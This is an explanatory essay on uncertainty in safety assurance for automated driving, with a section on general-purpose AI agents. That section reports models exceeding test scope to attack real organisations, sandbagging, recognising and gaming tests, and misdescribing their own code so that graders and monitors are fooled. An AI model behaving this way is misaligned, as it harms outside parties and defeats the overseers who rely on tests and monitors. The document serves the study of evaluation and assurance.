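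This reply is convincing but incomplete. An ordinary test also assumes that its photographs are a fair sample of the road, so assuming exchangeability is not an extra weakness of conformal prediction. Once engineers write this assumption down, they can look for violations. If 4% of prediction sets contained both answers during calibration and 15% do on the road, something has changed, and the engineers can notice this without labels.

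Other violations, such as the change at dusk after the council opened a bus stop, can be detected only with newly labelled data. If the prediction sets left out 30 of 1,000 newly labelled pedestrians, coverage would be about 97%, with a 95% interval from 95.7% to 98.0%. Chance in the original calibration would be unlikely to explain the shortfall, so the engineers would have good reason to withdraw the 99% claim.

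## Sources of uncertainty in general-purpose models that component taxonomies omit

A pedestrian detector performs one task on each image, and its output can be checked against a label. General-purpose models perform many tasks, such as writing code and reading reports, and the most capable are called frontier models. An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or file access, to work through a task in many steps.

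Suppose a carmaker uses an agent to maintain the detector's software. The agent reads error reports, changes code, runs tests and starts new training. The engineers want to claim that it takes an unauthorised action in no more than 1% of its tasks. Changing test labels so that the detector passes would be one such action.

### What the component taxonomies assume

Classifications written for components like the detector make four assumptions, usually without stating them.

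| Assumption | Pedestrian detector | Software agent |
|---|---|---|
| The task is fixed | Find pedestrians in an image | Do whatever an employee asks, including things nobody has listed |
| The operating domain is bounded | Country roads in daylight | Every file, program and website that the agent can reach |
| Labels define success | A person is there or isn't | Several repairs may work, and one that passes its tests may break something else |
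| Behaviour doesn't depend on being tested | The same image gets the same answer in the laboratory and in the car | A long task contains many clues that it is a test, and the agent may act on them |

The semantic gap between what people intend and what they specify affected a single definition, that of "pedestrian", but it can recur with every request to the agent. The agent can also change its own domain, because it may later read files that it has rewritten.

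### Capabilities that a test failed to bring out

Testers can show that a model can do something by getting it to do so once, but showing that it can't is much harder. Elicitation means bringing out what a model can do, for instance by rewording requests, adding tools or training it further. The elicitation gap is the difference between the best result testers got and the best anyone could get.

This gap matters most in an inability argument, which claims that a model is safe because it can't cause a certain kind of harm. Barrett, Fox and Krook (2025) study such an argument about cyber misuse in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*. Careless testing makes the model look safer in an inability argument, because each failed attempt counts as evidence for safety, whereas it usually makes a detector look worse than it is.

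For example, suppose testers ask a model 50 times to break into a practice server and it fails every time. They can be 95% confident that it succeeds less than 6% of the time when asked in that way. That limit doesn't apply to an attacker with better instructions, better tools and a month to work.

A single attempt can be misleading even on an easy question. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) grouped 544 easy questions into families of four closely related ones. One small model succeeded at least once in over 98% of the families but consistently in only 19%. A tester who tried once and saw a failure might have concluded that the model lacked the ability.

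According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers get far less time than before to study models ahead of release, while capabilities are becoming harder to measure. Models may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published an evaluation of ten methods for detecting it.

### Wording and repeated trials

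A detector normally gives the same answer each time it processes the same image, but an agent often responds differently to the same input because the software chooses each piece of text partly at random. A small early difference can then lead to a different course of action.

In 2026 AISI tested the hacking ability of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations. That is 21%, with a 95% interval from about 10% to 36%. If the runs were independent, testers who stopped after five would have had a 31% chance of seeing no such run.

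Good behaviour in a single run may also be luck. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines other tests in which the company's models broke into real outside systems. One model stopped as soon as it recognised that its target was real, but when researchers restarted it from points in the record of that run, it usually continued the attack.

A model's behaviour also depends on how its instructions are worded. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company that it took to be part of the exercise, but it did so much less often when given added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. A test with careful instructions could therefore overstate how well the carmaker's agent will behave when employees give it vague ones.

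Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models on repeated tries and close variants of the same questions. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across tries and variants.

A model that scores 97% with one attempt per question could fail at random on 3% of attempts, or it could always fail on the same 3% of questions.

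| | Fails at random | Always fails on the same questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on a single try | 97% | 97% |
| Correct ten times out of ten | 74% | 97% |
| Does a majority vote over repeated tries help? | Yes | No |

The five best models succeeded at least once in every family, so most of their failures look like inconsistency rather than a lack of ability. But 86% isn't an estimate for ordinary work, because Kelly and colleagues kept only starting questions that at least one of five models had failed in four tries. They also left out tasks with many steps, where small failure rates add up. If each step of a 20-step task succeeds independently 97% of the time, the whole task succeeds only 54% of the time.

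### Tools and surroundings that differ from the test

An agent consists of a model and the software around it, which supplies tools, instructions and limits. Kelly and colleagues excluded this software so that their results would reflect the model alone. Such a test is easier to interpret but gives the carmaker little evidence about its agent. Ten optional tools allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and the engineers won't test them all.

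What is added to a model after testing can raise or lower its risk. An agent tested on a closed network may later get a web browser. On the other hand, Anthropic ran its hacking tests without the safeguards that come with its released models, and later found that one set of these safeguards would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth.

Testing agents in conditions that resemble deployment can be dangerous. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute gave agents internet access because real attackers would have it. After some agents acted against real people, AISI tightened the controls. Its tests are now safer, but their results are weaker evidence about agents that operate without those controls.

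Testers are sometimes wrong about the set-up. In the incidents that Anthropic examined in September, the models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them. A first search of about 141,000 records found three incidents but missed some records that also showed internet access, one of which contained a fourth incident. A much wider search of about 481 million records found no other case as severe.

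Anthropic had not anticipated this behaviour in its checks before release, which had never included a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its scope. According to the company, building tests that give a representative picture of how a model behaves in use is an open research problem.

### Models that grade models

An agent's 40-step repair has no label marking it as acceptable or unacceptable. People could read every record, but this is slow, so engineers often have another model grade the repairs.

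Model graders can be very consistent. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), a model graded 15 handwritten exams twice, a week apart. The agreement between the two sets of marks was 0.96, where 1 is perfect, but the model agreed less closely with a human grader. Repeating the grading can't reveal a mistake the model makes every time.

Human graders are a poor standard too. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) cites a study of 28 people who marked programming work with the same marking guide. Their agreement was close to zero, and they were inconsistent even when re-marking the same work. The paper concludes that any examiner, human or machine, needs validation.

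Grading an agent is also difficult because the agent writes much of what the grader reads. When Anthropic tested whether its monitoring software would have caught the incidents, one type of monitor missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's written reasoning that the target was simulated.

People can be misled in the same way. In the informal LessWrong report *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes skimming a few runs that an automatic grader had marked as cheating. The model's explanations made the grader look wrong, but a closer look showed that the model had misdescribed its own code and the grader was right.

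If graders miss more of one agent's violations than another's, the agent with more violations can appear to have fewer. For example, if two agents each do 10,000 tasks and agent B gives more persuasive explanations, graders may miss more of agent B's violations.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with an unauthorised action | 80 | 150 |
| Share that the grader notices | 90% | 40% |
| Violations counted | 72 | 60 |
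| Measured rate | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| True rate | 0.8% | 1.5% |

B breaks the 1% limit but gets the better score. As in the search for unlabelled pedestrians, people should carefully check a random sample of the tasks that the grader passed. If they checked 1,000 of B's passed tasks and found 9 violations, the engineers would estimate B's true violation rate at about 1.5%.

### Recognition of tests

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in pre-release testing, a recent frontier model nearly always considered that it might be in an evaluation. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that test recognition in Chinese models rose from almost none to near the level of American models within months.

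A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave differently. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise a test, from evaluation invariance, which is behaving the same way whether or not the model believes it is being tested. In 43% of audit records for Claude Mythos 5.2, signals inside the model linked test recognition to a specific choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. These percentages don't show whether the choices became safer or more dangerous, or by how much.

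In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests with comparable decisions in real use, such as how to respond to a warning or a restriction. All six did worse in the tests. The gaps were largest for models that often stated a wrong idea of the test's purpose.

Hsu and Arnesen then changed the instructions. Telling an agent that it was in a test did not significantly change its success rate. Telling it the correct purpose of the test changed the rate substantially, and telling it a false purpose changed the rate substantially in the opposite direction.

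peralice found a large effect from a single added line. In one task, Claude Fable 5.2 took an improper shortcut in 34% of runs. When the instructions began by stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, the share fell to 7%. For the previous version it fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. They don't necessarily conflict with those of Hsu and Arnesen. The added line reveals that the test is about behaviour, so it hints at the purpose as well as announcing a test.

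Engineers therefore can't assume that tests err on the safe side. They may also disagree about how to interpret an improvement in test results. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. But the newer models were willing to do so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognise tests.

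Bad behaviour in a test is still informative when the model recognises that it is being tested. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating such behaviour as important evidence even if the model reasons that it is in a simulation. In the paper's experiments, Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Good behaviour in a test the model recognises is weaker evidence, because the model may have behaved well only because it recognised the test.

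### Attempts to extend the taxonomies

Porter, Calinescu and colleagues (2025), in *INSYTE*, offer a scheme that covers both traditional components and agents. It rates a system from 0 to 5 on eight dimensions and draws the result as a pattern on a chart with eight axes:

- underspecification and adaptiveness, which concern the design;
- breadth and depth of what the system does;
- diversity and dynamism (speed of change) of the environment;
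- independence from human intervention and from human oversight.

Applying the published descriptions of three of these dimensions to the two examples gives roughly the following.

| Dimension | Braking system with the detector | Software agent |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | 3: learned mostly from labelled data | 5: mostly given high-level objectives |
| Breadth | 0: one type of task | 5: variants of many types of task |
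| Depth | 1: a few routine steps | 4: many steps, most of them complex |

The agent's ratings show where its assurance argument may be weak. High breadth means that any test covers only a small share of the possible tasks. Porter and colleagues note that even experts are unlikely to be able to verify a system with high depth in real time, so an argument that relies on an employee catching mistakes needs extra support.

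Adaptiveness is the dimension closest to a taxonomy of uncertainty. It depends on where uncertainty arises, such as in a sensor or in users' behaviour, and on whether anybody foresaw it. One person who tried the scheme found this dimension hard to rate, because adaptiveness shows only after a system has met surprises in use. Porter and colleagues replied that people applying the scheme should rate the system as they intend it to operate. Such a rating is a claim that needs its own evidence.

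None of INSYTE's eight dimensions covers graders, elicitation or test recognition, so an agent that recognises every test could have the same pattern across all eight as one that recognises none. Fifteen of the 16 people who tried INSYTE thought it could be useful in their work, but the trial didn't examine whether it leads to better safety cases. Porter and colleagues discuss a rival scheme that describes agents by their autonomy, effect on the world, complexity of goals and generality, but they object that it treats freedom from intervention and freedom from oversight as the same thing.

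Work on language models has added other categories of uncertainty. Kirchhof and colleagues showed that definitions of epistemic uncertainty conflict, and they argue that the division into aleatoric and epistemic is too limited for agents that talk with users. They point to requests that leave out necessary information. If an employee writes "clean up the test data", the agent could reduce its uncertainty by asking what that means. More training data might not help, because the answer depends on what the employee meant.

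Barrett and colleagues start from the safety argument rather than the model. They apply Assurance 2.0, a method for building safety cases in which developers must look for defeaters. They find it hard to quantify confidence in a frontier safety case, though trying to do so can still improve the case. They also propose a way to decide which defeaters to investigate first.

One approach to the claims at the bottom of an argument uses a Delphi process in which every participant is a language model. Traditionally, experts give estimates, read one another's reasons and revise their estimates. Using models makes the process easier to reproduce and inspect, but reproducible judgements can still be inaccurate, as the exam grader shows. Models with similar training may also share a blind spot, as the members of an ensemble can.

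### Old categories under new names?

A safety engineer could object that agents only make familiar problems larger. The objection is strongest for inconsistency across trials, which is ordinary aleatoric uncertainty. Sensitivity to wording also resembles the behaviour of the image classifier that gave different outputs for two video frames that look alike.

Changes to tools and surroundings are also familiar. A test report for one version of a detector doesn't describe the next, and testing a detector with the wrong camera has the same weakness as testing an agent with the wrong tools. The mistaken belief that Anthropic's test environment was isolated is a false statement of context, which can undermine any assurance argument. Changes to tools and surroundings are easier to miss with agents because a user can add a tool in seconds without changing the model.

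Grading errors are label errors, and the same audits apply. But component taxonomies usually treat labels as independent of the system under test. That holds for a pedestrian detector, whose output can't affect how an annotator labels an image. It can fail for a general-purpose model, because the grader reads the model's answer and may be persuaded by it even when it is wrong.

Elicitation gaps closely resemble a long-standing problem in computer security, where a failed break-in does not prove that a system is secure. The component taxonomies have no good category for elicitation gaps. The closest is coverage of situations, but it concerns conditions that occur on the road, whereas an attacker searches for an approach that works.

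Test recognition can be treated as dataset shift in which the input feature "this is a test" is present in every test case and absent in real use. Reweighting fails because the test contains no cases without the feature, just as it failed when there were no night photographs. Engineers can fix that earlier problem by photographing roads at night, but any more realistic exercise they build for an agent is still a test that it might recognise. A newer model may also detect clues that an older one missed, so a test can become less informative even if nobody changes it.

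In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars whose software recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Engineers had written the instructions for this, so an inspector with the code could look for them. A frontier model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, but nobody writes instructions for it to do so, and the behaviour may vary with the wording of the task.

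The sceptic is therefore mostly right that the existing categories cover these sources of uncertainty. But a reviewer who used only the categories' names could easily overlook persuasive agents, determined attackers and tests that the model recognises as tests.

### Which sources yield an entry

Most of these sources can be attached to a definite claim in the carmaker's argument.

| Source | Claim that the entry weakens | Place in the argument |
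|---|---|---|
| Repeated trials and wording | The measured rate holds for requests as employees write them | Inference |
| Tools and surrounding software | The tested agent has the same tools and limits as the one in use | Context |
| Isolation of the test | The test environment has no internet connection | Context |
| Model graders | The grader notices at least a stated share of unauthorised actions | Evidence |
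| Test recognition | The agent behaves in use as it did in the tests | Inference |
| Elicitation | Nobody with a stated level of skill, time and tools can get the agent to do a stated harm | Inference |

Assurance claims that rely on elicitation have to be narrow. "The model can't help attackers" doesn't specify the attacker or the kind of help, so there is no clear limit to the worry that somebody might get more out of the model than the testers did. If the claim is limited to a skilled person with a month and ordinary tools, the testers can imitate that person.

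These sources of uncertainty can affect claims that developers make. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that the company's models "are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", which an elicitation gap would weaken. It also claims that severe and pervasive misalignment is unlikely to have gone unnoticed, given the company's assessment of its models, but the strength of that evidence depends partly on whether the models can recognize tests.

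For the carmaker's agent, the entry for test recognition could look like this.

| | Recognition of tests by the software agent |
|---|---|
| Assertion weakened | The inference from the rate of unauthorised actions in tests to the rate in use |
| What is not known | Whether the agent recognises the tests, and whether that changes what it does |
| How far the claim could be wrong | If the agent reacted as Fable 5.2 did in peralice's task, a rate of 1% in tests could mean about 5% in use; the difference could also be larger, smaller or in the other direction |
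| What would reduce the gap | A comparison of the agent's decisions in tests with similar decisions in its real work, as Hsu and Arnesen made for their six models |

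## Which kinds of uncertainty resist assessment

Several entries in the record of deficits have no known bound, including the one on the completeness of the domain description. One argument implies that some of them never will:

1. To assess a deficit, engineers need a bound or a ranking.
2. A bound requires a known range of possible outcomes.
3. Ontological uncertainty, or ignorance of something relevant that a model leaves out, is ignorance of that range.
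4. Engineers therefore can't assess ontological uncertainty.

ISO 21448 requires carmakers to show that a car is sufficiently unlikely to meet an unknown scenario that leads to hazardous behaviour. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) points out that the standard has no method for working out how many such scenarios exist or how probable they are. The standard does suggest 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk.

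A bound or a ranking is a modest request. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) ask only whether a risk is well below an acceptable threshold. Rankings can be easier to get than bounds, but when engineers judge that they understand country roads better than city centres, they are ranking their knowledge rather than the possible harm. They might know very little about a quiet lane where nothing dangerous ever happens.

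The claim about outcomes, which Burton and Herd take from Dow, is the weak point. Suppose an assurance claim limits how often the car brakes for an object that isn't there. On any stretch of road the car either does this or doesn't, so the engineers know all the possible outcomes, but they don't know all the possible causes. This leaves open whether they can bound the failures without listing the causes.

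### Counting failures instead of causes

Zero-failure testing does this. Engineers drive until the absence of failures is strong evidence that the failure rate is low. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, set out the reasoning for an emergency braking system, based on an example in ISO 21448. With illustrative traffic figures, it goes like this:

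1. Choose a benchmark. The system must not brake for ghosts more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. This is strict, because not every ghost stop leads to a collision.
2. Calculate the average distance between collisions. If vehicles drive 770 billion km a year and have 200,000 rear-end collisions, it is 3.85 million km.
3. Choose a statistical model. Under the Poisson distribution, a system exactly at the limit has a probability of e^(−d ÷ 3.85 million) of driving d km without a ghost stop.
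4. Set this probability to 5% and solve for d:

d = 3.85 million × ln 20 ≈ 11.5 million km

If the test cars drive 11.5 million km without a ghost stop, the engineers can be 95% confident that the system meets the limit. If they see one ghost stop, they need about 18.3 million km in total for the same confidence. Even a system that makes ghost stops half as often as the limit allows has only a 22% chance of driving 11.5 million km without one.

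The result covers causes that nobody has thought of, in proportion to how often they occur on the test roads. So a bound on the total rate doesn't require a list of causes, and the argument against assessing ontological uncertainty fails for this kind of claim.

The bound depends on the Poisson model's assumptions that ghost stops are independent and that their expected number grows in proportion to distance. If all the driving takes place between April and October, the result doesn't cover winter. It also applies to only one version of the software and one type of failure. Betschinske and colleagues repeat the procedure for each hazardous behaviour, so missed pedestrians would need their own test.

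The biggest obstacle is the distance that test cars must drive. According to Betschinske and colleagues, the same calculation gives unworkable distances for more highly automated cars. They reviewed ways to shorten the test and found that all had gaps or other substantial shortcomings, and that none could fully replace driving on real roads. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues work towards dividing the total risk into well-defined parts in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023), which would give engineers smaller claims to validate.

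### Estimating what is still unseen

Good–Turing estimation grew out of codebreaking by Alan Turing and I. J. Good in the Second World War. It estimates how often something new will turn up.

Suppose test cars record 2,000 triggering events, meaning occasions when something on the road made the detector fail, whether or not anyone was in danger. Engineers sort the events by cause and find 30 causes that occurred only once. The estimated chance that the next event will have a new cause is

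30 ÷ 2,000 = 1.5%

This is because, if we pick one event from the record at random, there is a 30 in 2,000 chance that its cause appears nowhere else in the record. Such an event would have surprised someone who had seen only the others.

Researchers in software testing have applied this estimate to fuzzing, in which a computer feeds a program many random inputs to find bugs. To apply it to cars, engineers would first have to be able to recognise a new cause. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023) offers a way to do this. When the existing model can't explain the failures in the data, the method adds a new triggering condition instead of just rejecting the model.

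The 1.5% does not measure harm. Suppose the 2,000 events occurred over 100,000 hours of driving. The next 100,000 hours should then include about 30 events with new causes. In the earlier example, known conditions caused 4 hazardous misses per 100,000 hours, and the limit was 5. The detector would stay within that limit only if at most one of the 30 new events was a hazardous miss. If all 30 were, the total would be 34.

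The estimate also depends on how finely the engineers divide causes. If they split "glare" into glare from wet roads, snow and shop windows, they will probably have more causes that occurred only once, and the estimate will rise even though the roads haven't changed.

Engineers may estimate the risk from unknown triggering events well and still be unable to reduce it enough. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that these events may have a heavy tail, meaning that very many rare kinds together make up a large share of the total. Finding enough of them could then cost more than any carmaker can afford. Suppose a car meets one unknown triggering event every 1,000 km. If there are ten equally common kinds, each turns up about every 10,000 km, and engineers can find and fix them all. If there are 10,000 kinds, each turns up about once in 10 million km, and fixing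 the first hundred removes only 1% of the problem. Good–Turing estimation can at least help to distinguish these cases, because in the second almost every event would be of a new kind.

### Smaller domains and monitored fleets

Engineers can also reduce how much of the environment is unknown. Burton and Herd cite an earlier safety argument for a simple learned function. That argument could be convincing because its developers were able to establish the relevant properties of both the environment and the model with high certainty.

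Restriction works best when something physical enforces it, such as a factory fence. A written exclusion can name only conditions that somebody has thought of. A carmaker can exclude fog from the operational design domain, but a car can't check for conditions that nobody foresaw.

The remaining response is to keep monitoring after release. ISO 21448 requires carmakers to monitor cars in the field, which includes checking the risk estimate they made at release. Barrett and colleagues recommend monitoring for contextual doubt, their term for doubt about outside factors that developers can't control. Burton and Herd suggest that good results could justify relaxing restrictions on where the cars drive, while a newly discovered triggering condition could lead to tighter restrictions or withdrawal.

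A fleet collects evidence quickly. If 10,000 cars each drive 15,000 km a year, they cover 11.5 million km in four weeks. But customers and everyone around them bear the risk during those weeks. If the system were ten times worse than the limit, the fleet would make about 30 ghost stops in that time. For this failure, carmakers could reduce the danger by running the software without letting it control the brakes and recording when it would have braked, though somebody would still have to check which of those decisions to brake were justified.

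With these methods, engineers can fill in part of what they left blank for unlisted conditions.

| | Unlisted causes on the test roads | Causes that appear after the test |
|---|---|---|
| Assertion weakened | The inference from known causes to the total rate of ghost stops | The inference from the test to later driving |
| What is not known | Which causes the list omits | What will change on the roads |
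| How far the claim could be wrong | With 95% confidence, the total is below one ghost stop per 3.85 million km, if the cars drove 11.5 million km without one | No known bound |
| What would reduce the gap | More driving on a fair sample of roads | Monitoring, which detects a new cause only after it has appeared |

The left-hand deficit is assessable and the right-hand one is only recordable, although both concern causes that nobody has imagined.

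### Confidence as a number

Some researchers want to go beyond single entries and calculate confidence in a whole argument. Such a calculation would also have to include doubts about missing hazards. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) describes several approaches, including such calculations.

| Approach | What analysts enter | Result for the main claim |
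|---|---|---|
| Bayesian networks | A probability for each piece of evidence, and how strongly each claim depends on those below it | One probability, such as 90% |
| Dempster–Shafer theory | Belief, disbelief and uncertainty for each piece of evidence | Three numbers that add up to 1, as in the related subjective logic |
| Baconian probability | A list of reasons for doubt | The number resolved out of the total, such as 8 out of 10 |

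A Baconian result of "8 out of 10" means that two of ten doubts remain unresolved. It doesn't mean 80% confidence, because those two doubts may be trivial or fatal.

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve techniques, mostly based on Bayesian networks or Dempster–Shafer theory. They tried to reproduce each published example and then changed its inputs to see whether the results stayed plausible. For nine of the twelve, they found a case with an implausible result. They had no suitable example to work from for the other three.

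One of Graydon and Holloway's cases concerns missing hazards. In the original example, a Bayesian network calculates confidence that a system is safe because its developers have eliminated hazards A and B. Graydon and Holloway changed only one input, the analyst's confidence that the list of hazards is complete.

| Confidence that the list of hazards is complete | Calculated confidence that the system is safe |
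|---|---|
| 99.9% | 90.0% |
| 85% (original example) | 89.5% |
| 0.1% | 86.4% |

The network includes ontological uncertainty, but in a way that barely affects the result. An analyst who is almost certain that the list is incomplete still ends up 86% confident that the system is safe.

In another case, a Dempster–Shafer technique gave a sufficiency score of 0.77 to the argument for a system with 21 hazards, one of which had very poor evidence. When Graydon and Holloway described 19 of the well-handled hazards as a single hazard, the score fell to 0.08, although the system and the evidence were unchanged. As with the named causes in Good–Turing estimation, the result depended on how people divided up the problem.

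A few odd cases don't show that a technique usually fails. Graydon and Holloway accept that such a technique could be accurate on average, but they argue that its proponents have to demonstrate this with experiments or historical studies. They object to deciding whether a critical system should go into service using results that no one has shown to be trustworthy, though they don't dispute the underlying mathematics.

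Practitioners seem to share these doubts. Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 people, recruited through the researchers' contacts, who had worked on real assurance cases. The interviewees preferred qualitative methods and most often gained confidence through peer review, searches for defeaters and checklists.

Researchers are still working on ways to quantify confidence. *Certus* (2025) presents a language for calculating it with fuzzy sets, in which membership is a matter of degree. Before each calculation, the software checks that the analyst's formulas follow 12 rules for handling defeaters. This check could prevent some implausible results, but it can't show that the analyst's starting judgements are right.

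### Soundness first

Bloomfield and Rushby don't think that a single number can express confidence in an argument. In their approach, Assurance 2.0, reviewers ask three questions.

- Is the argument sound? Each claim must follow logically from the claims below it, and the evidence at the bottom must be strong enough to accept.
- Have the developers looked hard for defeaters and dealt with those they found?
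- Are the doubts that remain small enough to accept?

They also allow probabilities, but only for arguments that have already been judged sound. They argue that this, together with strict rules for building arguments, removes many of the difficulties that Graydon and Holloway exposed. Assurance 2.0 requires an argument that goes through hazards one by one to include a separate claim that the list is complete. In the hazard example, an analyst with 0.1% confidence in that claim would have to reject the argument, and so would never calculate the 86%.

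For the remaining doubts, Bloomfield and Rushby derive an upper limit on the probability that the main claim is false:

P(claim is false) ≤ P(the reasoning leaves something out) + P(evidence is wrong) + P(a reasoning step is badly justified)

If these probabilities were 0.5%, 1% and 0.5%, the claim would have at most a 2% chance of being false. Engineers can grade each doubt as significant, minor or negligible without exact figures. They must resolve significant doubts, and they monitor minor ones because many of them together could exceed the acceptable level.

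The inequality holds only if the engineers have identified all the remaining doubts, and ontological uncertainty means that they may have missed some. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that nobody can know that a list of hazards is complete. An argument based on such a list therefore shows only that the engineers know of no circumstances in which the system is unsafe, not that there are none.

One suggestion is to judge a hazard analysis by the track record of its method and the diligence of the people who used it. This could support a ranking. If the same method had missed only minor hazards in a carmaker's last ten braking systems, engineers would have a reason to expect only minor omissions in the next. That reason is weaker if the next system contains a learned component and the earlier ones did not.

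Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025) are stricter in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*. They mark each claim "true", "false" or "uncertain", and use "true" and "false" only when the supporting knowledge is strong. If the justification for a reasoning step is uncertain, the step's conclusion is uncertain too, however good the other evidence is.

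One example is software that looks for cracks in photographs. It found about as many cracks as experts did in the same photographs, but experts might find more when they inspect the real structure. The claim that the software is as good as an expert's inspection therefore remains uncertain. Judging the claim uncertain avoids false precision, but claims about a detector for open roads would probably always be judged uncertain, because nobody can be sure that the domain description is complete.

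Hafver and colleagues allow engineers to treat an uncertain claim as an assumption if they can enforce it, or can detect when it fails and respond. Monitoring might meet this condition for a slow increase in ghost stops, but not for a hazard whose first sign is a death. The method has not yet been tested on a real assurance case.

### Doubts without a name

A checklist may help identify more doubts, even if it cannot identify them all. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) sorts defeaters from six safety arguments in ten papers into seven categories: faulty logic, operating context, evidence, requirements, system structure, deliberate attack and uncertainty. The sample is small, and many examples concern small drones.

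The uncertainty category contains the three familiar kinds. The paper illustrates each with a defeater for the claim that a drone reliably detects and avoids obstacles.

| Kind | Defeater | What engineers could do next |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | False sensor data cause the drone to miss obstacles | Test the sensors |
| Aleatoric | Random turbulence prevents the drone from avoiding an obstacle | Estimate how often strong turbulence occurs |
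| Ontological | An unforeseen phenomenon causes the drone to misidentify obstacles | Search more widely, with nothing particular to look for |

The ontological defeater would apply to any detector, good or bad, so a reviewer can't use it to decide which detectors to trust less. A defeater from the evidence category is more useful. For example, the data used to train a wind model may not include the winds around tall buildings. Somebody probably once overlooked those winds too, but engineers can now check for them.

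*Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026), written a year later by much of the same team, proposes a standard form for recording such doubts, with 16 criteria drawn from 46 papers. A card records who raised the doubt and why, which component it affects, how serious it is, what risk remains and what should prompt another look. For an "unforeseen phenomenon", engineers would have to leave the component and the severity blank, but they could still specify a prompt for another look, such as "any failure that two engineers can't explain within a week". That would tell them when to reassess the doubt, though it wouldn't bound the risk. The team has tried the cards on two case studies and leaves trials with users to future work.

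### When everything is uncertain

Burton and Herd reach a pessimistic conclusion about some systems, depending on how well engineers understand the environment, the task and the system's behaviour. The examples in this table are illustrative.

| Environment and task | System's behaviour | Can a convincing safety argument succeed? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly uncertain | Well understood | Perhaps eventually, with continuous development and evaluation | A simple rule that brakes for any large object on open roads |
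| Well understood | Highly uncertain | Perhaps | A neural network that sorts parts inside a fenced factory cell |
| Highly uncertain | Highly uncertain | Not conceivable with current methods | A neural network that looks for pedestrians in city traffic |

The last row deserves different treatment. Engineers who understand a system can work out how it would respond to something new, and those who understand its environment can test the system throughout it. Engineers who understand neither have test results but little idea how well those results apply beyond the conditions they tested.

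Zero-failure testing is the best counterexample. It tests the car without examining its internal workings, so engineers need neither an explanation of the network nor a list of hazards. A carmaker that completed 11.5 million km in city traffic without a ghost stop would have a strong argument that ghost stops are rare.

Burton and Herd could reply that statistical arguments rely on qualitative assumptions, and that whether next year's streets will resemble this year's is a question about the environment. But arguments about ordinary cars make the same assumption. The assumption is riskier for a neural network, which may respond very differently to two images that look alike to a person, so a small change in the streets could matter more. This weakens the argument but does not make it inconceivable.

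The verdict is also hard to test. It comes from analysing the structure of safety arguments, not from trying to build them for many systems and seeing which fail. Burton and Herd call for better measures of how complex a task and its environment are. Until those exist, "highly uncertain" has no threshold, so a defender of the verdict could dismiss any successful argument by saying that its environment wasn't highly uncertain.

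Pessimism about assessing uncertainty is most convincing for rare and severe harm. Suppose a regulator allows one pedestrian death per 500 million km. To show with 95% confidence that a detector meets this limit, a carmaker would need about 1.5 billion km without a death. Its fleet of 10,000 cars would take ten years to drive that far, and the carmaker would probably have replaced the detector's network several times by then.
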